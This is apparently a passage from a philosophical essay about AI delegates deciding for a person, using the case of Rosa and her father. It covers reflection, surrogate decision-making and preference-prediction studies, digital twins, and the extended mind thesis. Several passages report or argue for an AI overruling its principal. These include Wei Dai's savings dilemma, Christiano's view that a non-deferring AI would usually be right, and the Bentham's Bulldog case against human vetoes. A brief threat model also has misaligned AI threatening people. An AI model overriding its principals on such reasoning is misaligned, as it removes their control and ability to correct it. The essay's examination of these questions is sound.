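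The philosopher Joe Carlsmith develops this last difficulty. He thinks ideal-adviser theories get much of their appeal from cases like that of Alfred, who loves a puppy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. Alfred has made a simple factual mistake, but reflection mostly involves resolving conflicts between things a person cares about, and full information doesn't determine how to resolve them. The result may depend on the order in which she reads books, meets people and has experiences. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns altruists who read it into egoists. An altruist who hears about the novel has to decide whether reading it is part of reflecting well, and she would give different answers before and after reading it.

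The principal could use her own views about good reflection to choose a method of reflection, but those views may conflict as well. Asking which method her ideal self would choose is circular, because she needs a method to find out who her ideal self is. Nor does it help to pick a method she would approve of after using it, since someone who has been through almost any process, including brainwashing, may be grateful for it.

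Suppose Rosa could begin her reflection with six months at her father's side or with six months talking to colleagues and old friends. She would eventually learn the same facts either way, but she would decide to move if she began with her father and to stay if she began with her colleagues and friends. A superhuman delegate might predict both decisions perfectly, but that would not settle what she would want after reflection, because the answer depends on how she begins. If the delegate chose how she begins, it would be making the decision for her.

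Carlsmith still sees some use in thinking about ideal selves, since different idealized versions of a person may agree on a good deal. Every reflective version of Rosa, for example, would want the delegate to stop a fraudster from emptying her savings. Where the versions disagree, Carlsmith thinks a person can treat them as advisers but eventually has to choose, and that the choice partly shapes who she is. If Rosa hasn't made that choice yet, a delegate can't discover it by forecasting better.

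Disagreement of this kind is most likely over what L. A. Paul calls transformative choices. Her best-known example is deciding whether to become a vampire. The vampires all say they love it, but nobody can know what it is like beforehand, and becoming one changes what a person cares about. A delegate could reduce this difficulty by forecasting how Rosa would feel after a year of caring for her father. It would still have to decide whether to follow the preferences she has now or the ones she would have after that year.

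Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If someone's new values follow from her old ones, she hasn't really changed, and if they don't, it's hard to see how she could have caused the change herself. Callard answers that people can aspire to a value before they fully grasp it, as a student may sit through concerts hoping to come to love the music. Rosa could aspire to be a devoted daughter in this way, starting with a weekend a month. If the delegate predicted the outcome and moved her straight there, she might have the new life without having done the work that would have made its values her own.

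### Losing ground or being overruled

A delegate that waits for its principal to make up her mind may put her at a disadvantage. In Paul Christiano's plan, delegates compete while people think, so the plan depends on delegates being able to compete well without knowing what their principals will finally want. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines that misaligned AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, an equally large group of people could use a matching strategy to gain about as much *flexible* influence, meaning influence they can decide how to use later. People should then end up with around 99% of the influence. "Stealing" is a term from game theory and doesn't require anyone to spy on the AI or copy it.

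Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to work with, though not strictly true. He lists eleven ways it could fail and considers failure to align AI the most important. Two others concern human vulnerability. People need food and clean air, so an AI that doesn't care about people can threaten them with a plague. And if an AI defines its goals by what its principal wants, anyone who can change her mind can attack it.

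Wei Dai replied that people also make mistakes about what is worth having, and that a delegate must either respect those mistakes or correct them. Suppose Rosa distrusts shares and tells her delegate to keep her $100,000 in a savings account at 2% a year, while her neighbours' delegates earn 7%. After 20 years she has about $149,000, and a neighbour who started with the same amount has about $387,000. Her delegate can obey and let her fall behind people whose delegates don't defer to such fears, or it can overrule her and invest the money so that she keeps up. Dai compared this position to playing chess against a superhuman AI. She may know that her opponent is winning every exchange, but all she can do about it is let her own AI choose all her moves.

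Christiano answered that he had in mind broader instructions than "start a car company", such as "make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control" of the company and its profits. He also meant the preferences the principal would have on reflection. An ordinary person can't tell whether she is really in control of a complicated situation, so a delegate that serves her wish to stay in control has to consider what she would think if she understood the situation. He added that if an AI that understood people well decided not to defer to them, we should expect it to be right on average.

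Another commenter objected that reflection is supposed to change people's minds, so a delegate that acts on what its principal would want after reflection will often displease the principal now. Christiano replied that he would rather have an AI that satisfied his "actual preferences" than any other kind. He admitted that no particular process of reflection is certain to capture those preferences, since after reflecting he might turn out to be selfish and opposed to what he values now.

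His answer works fairly well for the savings account. Rosa probably cares more about being secure in old age than about avoiding shares, and she might happily give the delegate the broader instruction if it explained the difference. His answer works less well when she cares about how the delegate gets a result. If she refuses to let it use her brother's private letters in bargaining with him over their father's care, she will get a worse deal, but a delegate that calls this a mistake may just disagree with her about what brothers and sisters owe each other. The dilemma also arises only when Rosa has a competitor. She has none when she is deciding whether she wants to live near her father, so the delegate can't justify overruling her on that by saying she will fall behind.

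### Patients nobody can ask

Doctors already act on predicted wishes when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia and has left no instructions. Under the law or professional guidance in many countries, a surrogate, usually a relative, should decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that following that choice is right. Researchers can test how well people answer the factual question.

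Researchers usually test surrogates' accuracy by asking healthy people or patients what treatment they would want in an imagined emergency and asking their relatives to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that across 16 studies, with 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 pairs of answers, surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than next of kin. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found a median agreement of 71% in the studies it reviewed, ranging from 33% to 100%.

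Even these figures overstate how well relatives know a patient's wishes, because many people give the same answer. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-surrogate pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always guessing "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified only one of the five patients who would have refused it.

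Shalowitz and colleagues compared how well relatives and a simple rule predicted patients' treatment preferences. The rule assumed that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. Although it contained no information about the individual patient, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases in scenarios where the comparison was possible, and relatives were right in 78.4%.

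The evidence is mixed on whether talking in advance helps surrogates. Shalowitz and colleagues found that discussing a patient's wishes didn't make surrogates more accurate, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that such talks may only make people less likely to say they don't know. But in one study of 50 pairs in the dementia review, surrogates who had discussed the matter did better.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first preference predictor built with machine learning. The predictor was trained on data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. It was right up to 70.6% of the time, more often than the participants' own partners but well below the 95% one might hope for from Rosa's delegate.

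Some ethicists dislike the idea of treating a patient according to what people of her age and background want. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed adapting a language model to the patient's own data, such as her emails and medical records. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, objected that a language model can't grasp the personal reasoning behind someone's wishes and may fall back on the views most common in its training data. Starke and Jox both later worked on the Swiss predictor.

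*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends the proposal against its critics. It argues that knowing a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma is helpful even if nobody knows exactly why. A model might also find an email in which he said he would never want to live like a friend's father after a stroke, and the family could then judge how much that remark should count. The paper supports using the tool to inform relatives and doctors, but in most contexts it opposes relying on the tool alone.

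Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, thinks the family should see the email without the model's prediction. If the patient's records contain her views on the question, her family can read them directly, see when and to whom she wrote them, and judge whether she was joking. If the records don't contain her views, the model will still produce an answer in her style, and her family may mistake a guess about people in general for evidence about her. Marchegiani proposes a system that searches the records and shows relevant passages word for word. This seems right when the patient once addressed the question, but it overlooks cases where she never did and many small remarks might together reveal a good deal about her, even though no single one is worth showing to her family.

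Nobody can fully check any of these methods. Earp and colleagues point out that the patient may die, and that if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants. Predictions of what someone would want after reflection are similarly hard to check, because the reflection hasn't happened. But Rosa is conscious, and when patients can decide for themselves, doctors ask them. Substituted judgment is usually justified on the grounds that the patient can no longer speak for herself, so a defender of delegates that act on predicted wishes can't rely on it alone.

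### AI models of individuals

Rosa's delegate has far more information to work from than a relative deciding for a hospital patient. Researchers have built "digital twins", AI models meant to answer questions as a particular person would, and some early results were impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with people and tested how well the agents reproduced those people's answers. They compared this with how well the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The agents did 83% as well as the people on a general social survey and 66% as well on economic games. But agents given only basic facts such as age and sex did 74% as well on the survey.

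In a harder test, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions and had it predict that person's answers in 19 new studies (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*). These digital twins scored 0.748 for accuracy, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. The twins' answers correlated only weakly with those of their human counterparts, at about 0.20 on average.

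Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can look accurate while capturing little that is specific to its person. If most people rate a proposal 6 out of 7, a model that always predicts 6 will seldom be far off. They therefore examined how each person's answers differed from the average. More than half of that variation persisted when the same people answered again about four weeks later. The AI model captured only about a tenth of the part that was specific to particular questions, such as liking jazz more than most people but coriander less. A person's own earlier answer captured 58% of that part.

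In all four datasets, guessing the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the AI model. Training two models further on human answers made them worse at predicting this individual part, even though one model's answers then showed more of the variety found in real people's. This supports Starke and Jox's worry about common views. It also means a delegate could write in Rosa's voice and still predict what most people would want.

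We may not be able to infer much about a superhuman delegate from these results. The researchers tested models up to Gemini 3 Pro on survey records, while Rosa's delegate would be far more capable and would have years of her letters and choices. A standard statistical method that also learned from other people's answers to the same questions did two to three times as well as the AI model, so the records held information the model wasn't using. A more lasting limitation is that all these studies predicted what people say when asked, not what they would say after months of thought. A delegate that learned to predict Rosa's quick answers perfectly would also reproduce her mistakes.

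### Eighty and ninety-five

Suppose Rosa faces 100 yes-or-no choices and has settled on one way of reflecting, so that each choice has one answer she would reach on reflection. Her quick choices match that answer 80 times, and her delegate's predictions match it 95 times. If the delegate acts on its predictions, the number of choices that go against what she would want on reflection falls from 20 to 5.

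If her mistakes and the delegate's are unrelated, the 100 choices divide like this:

| | Delegate's prediction is right | Delegate's prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa's quick choice is right | 76 | 4 |
| Rosa's quick choice is wrong | 19 | 1 |

They disagree 23 times, and the delegate is right in 19 of those cases, about 83%. So when Rosa objects to a prediction, she has about a 17% chance of being right, more than three times the 5% implied by the delegate's overall record. She is still more likely to be wrong, but a delegate that cites its 95% record to win an argument with her overstates its case.

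The total also hides which choices go wrong. Suppose a mistake costs her 1 in each of 95 ordinary choices and 50 in each of five life-changing ones. If everyone's mistakes are spread evenly, Rosa makes one life-changing mistake and 19 ordinary ones, which cost her

50 + 19 = 69.

Rosa would lose about 17 on average from the delegate's mistakes. If all five mistakes are about the life-changing choices, she loses 250, even though the delegate is still right 95 times in 100. Just two such mistakes are enough to make the delegate do worse than Rosa, because with three ordinary ones they bring the loss to 103.

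There is some reason to expect this pattern. Rosa has booked hundreds of trains but has never before chosen between her father and her job, so the delegate has little evidence of how she would make that choice. Different ways of reflecting are also most likely to disagree about life-changing choices. Rosa may be bad at these choices too, and a good delegate would at least keep a separate record of its accuracy for each kind of choice. But the record for life-changing choices would be hard to compile, because Rosa could check a prediction only by doing the months of thinking it was supposed to save her.

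Suppose the delegate is always right. Rosa's life goes exactly as she would want on reflection, but she hasn't reflected. The delegate's accuracy settles the factual question in substituted judgment but leaves the moral claim open. Most people would object to cancelling a referendum even if a pollster could predict the result perfectly, and they wouldn't count the forecast as having voted. Rosa's wishes affect what happens, since different wishes would have led to a different forecast, but she may not know that there was anything to decide.

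It would be different if she had told the delegate to follow its forecasts in some area, knowing roughly how it makes them and how often they are wrong. That would be a limited, informed second-order decision, the kind with the best claim to count as her own.

### Acting on a prediction or passing it on

The delegate could instead tell Rosa what it predicts and let her choose. Whether this improves her choices depends on how she responds in the 23 cases where they disagree. If she accepts *a* of its 19 good corrections and keeps *k* of her own four good choices, the number that match her reflective verdict is

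76 + *a* + *k*.

If she ignores the delegate, she gets 80. If she always gives in, she gets 95, the same as if it had acted without asking. If she could always tell which of them was right, she would get 99, which neither could reach alone. Suppose she accepts 15 valid corrections and keeps three of the good choices that the delegate disputes. She gets 94, one fewer than if the delegate had acted without asking, and she has made all the choices herself.

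The principal doesn't have enough attention to reflect on every choice and tell the delegate what she wants, so this approach suits a few large choices. Those are also the choices where good average performance could hide a delegate's mistakes.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. If the delegate tells Rosa that she would be glad to have moved, she may start to look forward to moving, and her later gladness won't show that the prediction was right. The delegate can reduce this problem by telling her what it expects to change her mind, so that she can check the prediction instead of just deciding whether to believe it. If it expects her to feel differently after seeing how her father manages in winter, for example, she can visit in January and find out. It can also do what Marchegiani recommends for patients and show her what she wrote to her brother last spring, which she may remember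 writing while angry.

Replacing Rosa's choice with a prediction is easier to justify when nobody can ask her. If she is unconscious after an accident, someone will have to decide about her treatment, and a delegate that knows her well may do better than her brother. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a predictor could draft a person's instructions for such emergencies while she can still correct them. Rosa would then be approving a forecast of her own wishes, so it would matter a great deal whether she read it.

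Rosa's landlord wants an answer about the lease in three weeks. Her delegate tells her that it expects her to regret a two-year term, mainly because of how her father's last four letters sound, and shows her the letters. The delegate has also asked the landlord about a six-month extension, which would cost her $80 more a month. She rereads the letters, calls her father, and decides to renew for two years anyway. Under the rule Yudkowsky proposed for friends, her decision settles the matter. If the delegate turns out to be right, she will have a lease to get out of, but she will know what information she had when she signed it.

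## Whether a delegate can be part of its principal's self

When the delegate showed Rosa her father's letters and left the decision about the lease to her, it treated her as a separate person whose wishes it could predict but whose decision it should respect. One defence of delegation denies that they are separate. If the delegate is part of Rosa, as her memory is, then its decisions are hers and she has handed nothing over. *AI as IA* (2025) considers a similar argument about Theodore, a man who lets an AI adviser do his ethical reasoning. According to this argument, if the adviser has become an extension of his mind, Theodore reasons authentically whenever it reasons for him.

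### Otto's notebook

The argument relies on the extended mind thesis, which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) put forward in *The extended mind*. They start with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player needs about a second to rotate a shape in her head, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose and press a button that rotates it on the screen. Players often press the button just to see whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers count this as part of the player's thinking, because we would call it thinking if it happened in her head. This rule has become known as the parity principle.

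Clark and Chalmers then extend the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers.

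Many people object that Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that nobody describes Inga as first believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Otto is so used to the notebook that he consults it with as little thought as Inga gives to using her memory.

### A notebook with ideas of its own

Clark and Chalmers point to four features of Otto's case. He rarely acts without consulting his notebook when it is relevant, he can easily find the information in it, he automatically accepts what he reads, and each entry is there because he consciously accepted it in the past.

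Rosa's delegate is as constant as any notebook, since she hasn't arranged any treatment without it in two years. Access is less straightforward. She can get her dose or her brother's birthday at once by asking. But Otto can read everything in his notebook, while Rosa gets one page about the move, drawn from forecasts she couldn't finish reading.

The trust condition is a bigger obstacle. In Clark's later wording, it requires that a person usually accept the information without the critical scrutiny she would give "the opinions of other people". He thinks a web search on a phone fails this test, and that other people usually fail it too. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls such automatic acceptance the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended".

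Rosa meets this condition perfectly if she would sign any page the delegate gave her, but if she asks what it left out and argues with it, she is consulting it, and by this condition it stays outside her mind. The case for counting the delegate as part of her mind is therefore strongest when she is rubber-stamping, which makes it a poor defence against the charge that she has stopped deciding. Inga doesn't scrutinise her memory either, but she isn't rubber-stamping, because her memory gives her only the museum's address and she still decides whether to go.

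The delegate does worst on the condition that the person has endorsed the information in the past. Otto wrote every line in his notebook, but Rosa had never considered moving to her father's city before the delegate proposed it. At most, she had endorsed the delegate as a source of proposals. Clark and Chalmers doubt that past endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire beliefs without noticing. Dropping the condition would let the delegate's conclusions count as Rosa's, but it would also remove the main reason for calling Otto the author of his notebook's contents.

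A notebook also does nothing until Otto opens it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss initiative using Digital Andy, a chatbot they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy. A separate program finds relevant passages in 58 of his publications and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. The model receives the passages without requesting them. Smart and colleagues call this the agency problem and conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system.

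Rosa is in a similar position to the language model. The delegate noticed the change in her father's letters, looked for a clinic and put a page in front of her. This makes the comparison with Otto much weaker, but it doesn't by itself rule out merger, because memories also come to people unasked. A smell might remind Inga of the museum, for example.

Clark and Chalmers also allow that another person could be part of someone's mind. Their examples include a partner in an unusually interdependent couple, a secretary, and a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals. They say the waiter's knowledge might even count as the customer's extended desire. The delegate is more like the waiter than the notebook, because it acts on a picture of Rosa. A waiter who remembers that she likes the soup is storing a preference she already has, but if he brings her a dish she has never tried because he predicts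 that she will love it, he has made a choice for her, however good his prediction.

### Part of the mind or a support for it

Two prominent objections apply even to the notebook. One is Adams and Aizawa's charge, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, that Clark commits a "coupling-constitution fallacy" by inferring that one thing is part of another because the two interact closely. Nerves interact closely with the muscles they control, for example, but aren't part of them.

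Adams and Aizawa propose that a process counts as thinking only if it involves contents that don't get their meaning from convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from a convention shared by English speakers, but Adams and Aizawa deny that his brain states get theirs this way.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind* that he never claimed a pencil could think. A single neuron in the visual system can't think either, yet it is part of a system that can. He and Chalmers proposed their conditions to distinguish objects that become part of such a system from objects the system merely uses. He also denies that every part of a thinking system needs the special kind of content. If Martians could store images of printed pages in their heads and read them later, we would count those images as part of their memory, even though the meaning of the printed words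 depends on convention.

Clark's reply seems good enough to clear the notebook argument of a simple fallacy, but a capable delegate changes the dispute. Adams and Aizawa support their view partly by pointing out that phones, cameras and DVD players can't use language, recognise faces in varied conditions or drive a car. AI systems now do all of these things, so it is harder to deny that what goes on inside a delegate resembles thinking. Yet this doesn't help the merger claim much. Clark could compare the notebook to a neuron because neither thinks on its own. If the delegate does think on its own, it may be a second thinker working for Rosa, no more a part of her than a brilliant secretary would be.

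The philosopher Robert Rupert's *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004) distinguishes extended cognition from a more modest picture, *embedded* cognition, in which people rely heavily on their surroundings but do their thinking inside their own bodies. For example, someone who wants to speak to a friend, when nobody else is in the room, can turn towards whatever is moving instead of comparing everything she sees with a detailed mental picture of him. The absence of other people makes her task easier, but she still does all the thinking herself.

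Rupert argues that if the embedded view explains the evidence equally well, scientists should prefer it because it requires a smaller change to existing theory. He adds that needing to know about one thing to understand another doesn't mean that the first is part of the second. Historians of Germany's invasion of Poland need to know about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion.

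Clark replies in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups* that the cautious view obscures more than it protects. Other defenders no longer require a tool to work like something in the head. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) describes a "second wave" of theorists who think a tool can complement the brain, creating a joint process that would be different without the tool. That suits a delegate better, since it needn't reason as Rosa does. But a joint process needs both parties to take part. Rosa and her delegate may be thinking together when they spend an evening arguing about the move, whereas if it turns down a flat while she sleeps, she contributes only the information it already has about her.

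Clark is optimistic about AI. In a short interview that Stephen Downes quotes, he says people will soon routinely extend their minds with "more personalized A.I." But according to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues in his 2025 paper on generative AI that, while AI systems can in principle be parts of an extended mind, people need "extended cognitive hygiene". By this he means critical habits for ensuring that outside help improves their thinking instead of degrading it.

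This advice is hard to reconcile with the original trust condition, because Rosa can't both examine what the delegate gives her and accept it automatically. She could test the delegate in advance and then trust it, as people have their eyes tested and then believe what they see. That might work for her dose, which a pharmacist could check, but it would be much harder for a decision like the move.

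### From memory to will

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, they have shown only that a notebook can hold some of his beliefs. To conclude that a delegate's decisions are Rosa's, someone would need separate arguments that the delegate can do her reasoning, that it can do her willing, and that what it wills is hers because the delegate is part of who she is.

Memory is the easiest of a delegate's functions to count as part of its principal's self. The delegate's list of Rosa's medicines plays much the same part in her life as Otto's notebook does in his, and if she loses access to it, she loses something she knew.

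Reasoning is a harder case, and Clark discusses an objection from Terry Dartnall that shows why. Suppose someone has a chip in his head containing a treatise on nuclear physics. He doesn't know any nuclear physics as a result, and he may not even understand the language of the treatise. Clark answers that stored text contributes to a mind only in the context of everything else the person does with information, as when Otto reads the address and acts on it.

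The same answer limits what Rosa can claim. When someone works out a long multiplication on paper, she carries out the steps and uses each result in the next. Rosa's delegate can weigh thousands of medical studies and change her dose without her doing any of the reasoning. She ends up with the right dose, but it would be odd to say she had worked it out.

A will is different again, because a desire can be in someone's head without being her own. Frankfurt's unwilling addict has the craving in his own head, and he is still helpless against it. The parity principle can at most give something outside the body the status it would have had inside. If a process in Rosa's brain chose a new city for her and made her sleepwalk there, we would call the process mental, but we wouldn't call the move her decision. So even if the delegate is part of her mind, its decisions are hers only if she endorses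 them, and the questions about understanding, influence and the power to refuse still apply.

People can also form intentions together with a machine. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtention" for cases in writing and drawing where generative AI contributes while the person's intention is still taking shape. Rosa's letter, in which the delegate had her say that she missed her father more every year, may be an example. She may have discovered a feeling she already had or adopted one the delegate offered her, and she can't easily tell which. The risks the paper discusses include alienation, loss of authenticity and unequal power.

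Clark and Chalmers do claim that the self extends beyond the body. They regard stored beliefs as part of who someone is, so if some of Otto's beliefs are in his notebook, part of Otto is outside his body. They think the alternative is to limit the self to what someone is conscious of at the moment. Gertler (2007), in *Overextending the mind?*, accepts much of their argument but takes that alternative. She concludes that the mind consists only of the experiences and thoughts someone is currently having. On her view, Rosa's mind excludes the delegate's files along with most of what Rosa has known since childhood.

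Many readers will find both conclusions hard to accept. Rupert notes that even Clark has sometimes resisted the idea of an extended self, partly because of worries about agency and moral responsibility. For example, if the delegate breaks a promise to Rosa's brother while she is asleep, she may owe him an apology because she put it in charge, but few people would say she decided to break her word.

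### When the added part does most of the thinking

Otto's notebook is a small addition to Otto, but a superhuman delegate might do nearly all of the thinking in the combined system, so we can also ask whether the person has become an addition to the delegate. Schneider (2024), a philosopher, argues that many people are already becoming nodes in a "global brain network" of people and AI services. People could matter to such a network without directing it.

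Clark and Chalmers observe that removing the external part of a coupled system makes the system perform worse, just as removing part of the brain would. We can use this as a test and apply it to Rosa as well as to the delegate. In the earlier example of 100 choices, Rosa alone scored 80 and the delegate 95. If she always accepts the delegate's choice, removing the delegate lowers the score from 95 to 80, while removing her judgment leaves it at 95. By this measure the system can do without her, though her judgment would add four points if she could always tell which of them was right.

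Conscious deliberation may always have been a small part of what Rosa's brain does, so it is too soon to conclude that she has become a minor component. Keith Butler objected to the extended mind because the brain makes the final decisions, and Clark answered that the same test would exclude most of the brain. If only the frontal lobes made the final decisions, the rest of Inga's brain wouldn't belong to her mind, and neither would her memories.

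Clark's answer works well for memory, which nobody expects to make decisions, but it is less reassuring about a delegate, which does. Although Rosa's visual system processes far more than she notices, it doesn't consider whether she would be happier in another city and decide how to tell her. The delegate models her as a person to inform, predict and look after. A person whose self has expanded can normally do more of what she sets out to do. But if most of the aims also come from the delegate, it is more accurate to say that a larger system has formed around her.

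She would still be the one who feels lonely in her father's city or glad to be there. The whole arrangement may exist for her benefit, so "minor component" is wrong if it suggests that she matters less. It means that she does little of the deciding, like a child in a household run for the child's benefit.

### Whether people feel that the result is theirs

If people merged easily with their AI systems, they might feel that the systems' work was their own. Fiona Draxler and colleagues tested something close to this in a 2024 paper on the "AI ghostwriter effect". In two studies, with 30 and 96 people, participants produced short personal texts with varying amounts of help from a language model. They generally didn't feel they owned the AI-generated text, but they tended not to name the AI as an author when they put their names to it. The more influence they had over a text, the more they felt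 it was theirs. Personalising the model to a participant's writing didn't change the effect.

The last result is a problem for the merger claim, which holds that a delegate's close knowledge of its principal makes its work hers. In this experiment, contributing to the text increased people's sense of ownership more than having a machine that could write like them. But the participants had only just started using the system, and two years of daily use might make a difference.

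Automation seems to weaken the feeling of agency in a similar way. In a 2012 experiment, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at four levels of automation. Participants reported how much control they felt they had and estimated the time between an action and its result. People tend to experience that interval as shorter when they have acted voluntarily, so psychologists use these estimates as an indirect measure of felt agency. By both measures, the sense of agency fell as automation took over more of the task.

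Other evidence shows that people can feel they own a choice they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, an experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. They often readily explained the choice they hadn't made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had.

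Rosa might likewise explain sincerely why she wanted to move, even if the delegate had chosen for her. She would probably notice if it took her to the wrong city, since people care far more about where they live than about which of two strangers' faces they choose. Still, these experiments suggest that people can feel in charge when they have no influence, and can also fail to notice the influence they have. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that users can often provide evidence that no one else can about whether an AI system extends their thinking or makes them harmfully dependent. They know things about their own use that a company can't see, but a sense of ownership is among the less reliable things they can report.

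### Disagreement, replacement and copying

Suppose the delegate recommends the move and Rosa refuses. If the delegate is part of her, this is an inner conflict, like wanting both to get up early and to stay in bed, and nothing in the extended mind thesis implies that her biological side should decide. The delegate might even claim that most of Rosa favours moving, because it did most of the thinking. If her refusal settles the matter, they are behaving like a principal and her agent. A designer who took the merger literally would have less reason to let her refuse, since people don't need their own permission to act. Treating the delegate as part of Rosa was supposed to show that she had lost nothing, but it could lead to her losing the power to overrule it.

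A person can be divided and still have authority over her parts, as when she resists a craving. A defender might make this point, but it brings back Frankfurt's question about which side the person identifies with. Rosa can't answer that question by pointing out that both sides belong to her.

Suppose the company replaces Rosa's delegate overnight with a new model that has all the same files. The records of her medicines and her brother's birthday are unaffected, just as Otto would lose nothing if he copied his notebook into a new one. But the new model weighs the same facts differently and recommends paying for a nurse. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who is physically identical to him from the skin inwards but believes the museum is on 51st Street because that is the address in his notebook. By the same reasoning, if the old delegate's judgments were Rosa's own, then replacing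 it changed her mind about her father while she slept. It seems much more natural to say that her adviser changed.

Rosa's attachment to the old delegate could still matter. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* argues that a company needs a proportionate justification for disrupting a system someone reasons with, even if the system only supports their thinking. According to *New Scientist*, Clark also worries about how vulnerable people will be if the AI services they think with become unavailable. Rosa can therefore object to losing her delegate without proving that it was part of her.

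Copying is even harder to reconcile with merger. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026) describes a personal agent that runs as several "clones", including one for work and one for social life, that share one model of the user. One of Rosa's clones might promise her brother that she will pay half the cost of their father's care, while another commits the same money to a clinic. If the clones are only her assistants, she has a coordination problem, but if each clone is Rosa, she has made two incompatible promises without being confused or dishonest, and without knowing about either.

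This difficulty comes from treating each copy as the person who decides, not from sharing information. Clark points out that his memories would still be his if someone else could tap into them, and Rosa's medical records are equally hers in every clone.

*Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) reports that developers have begun to publish instructions that encode how a colleague or parent communicates, including an "immortal skill" meant to preserve someone after death. It argues that AI systems closely coupled with their users will gradually move from modelling their users' minds to forming part of them. Suppose Rosa dies and her delegate goes on answering her brother's letters in her voice. It might give him the advice she would have given, and he might be glad to have it. But Rosa's death ended the coupling, and a second copy of the delegate could be writing to her cousin at the same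 moment. Her brother would have good reason to treat the letters as a record of her and to go on missing her.

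## Whether leaving decisions to a better judge is a loss

If the delegate isn't part of Rosa, then letting it decide means leaving her decisions to something else. Suppose she understands the arrangement, can end it whenever she likes, and has good evidence that her delegate would choose better than she would in nearly every part of her life. She could then make an informed choice to hand over almost every decision. Defenders of that choice would say that she loses little except the trouble of deciding, while critics would say that she gives up something that good results can't replace.

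### The case for handing over

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI. The essay is about decisions humanity makes together, such as how to use the resources of space, but its main argument also applies to one person's decisions. The essay argues that AI systems could surpass people in virtue, intelligence and speed. Once they do, the AI will usually be right when it disagrees with a person, so a human veto will make decisions worse on average, just as letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's moves wouldn't improve his chess.

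The essay sets conditions for handing decisions to an AI. People should have strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other aims, and it should have proved itself on smaller jobs, such as running a company. It should have stable values but still change them for good reasons, and an early handover should be reversible.

A critic might ask why people shouldn't take the AI's advice but still make the decision themselves. Bentham's Bulldog answers that people often ignore good advice, and that those who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely change what they eat. Rosa might agree with everything her delegate says about exercise and still not exercise. This is a strong point, and people already act on it when they have pension contributions taken from their pay before they can spend the money.

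Defenders also argue that groups have lost relative power before without suffering for it. European aristocrats lost much of their influence as industry grew, but many of their descendants live longer and more comfortably than they did. Retired people can live well even though nobody needs their labour, provided the law protects their savings. Bentham's Bulldog adds that every generation hands the world to the next, and few people would want to stop this by fixing today's values forever.

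These examples show that people can lose power over others and still do well, but they are less informative about losing charge of one's own life. An earl whose tenants no longer obeyed him could still decide whom to marry and how to spend his days. Rosa could keep all her money and her vote while making very few of her own choices. In that respect she would resemble the earl before his decline, when a steward ran the estate and brought him papers to sign.

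The forum essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a far stronger mind can leave weaker ones real decisions. Physics governs every detail of what people do without coercing them, and a superintelligence could likewise shape the world while leaving people's choices, and the consequences, their own. It could even leave enough problems unsolved that people still had worthwhile challenges. The essay still counts permanent disempowerment as a loss, because people would have only a tiny share of the universe's resources and so couldn't grow into minds as capable as those in charge.

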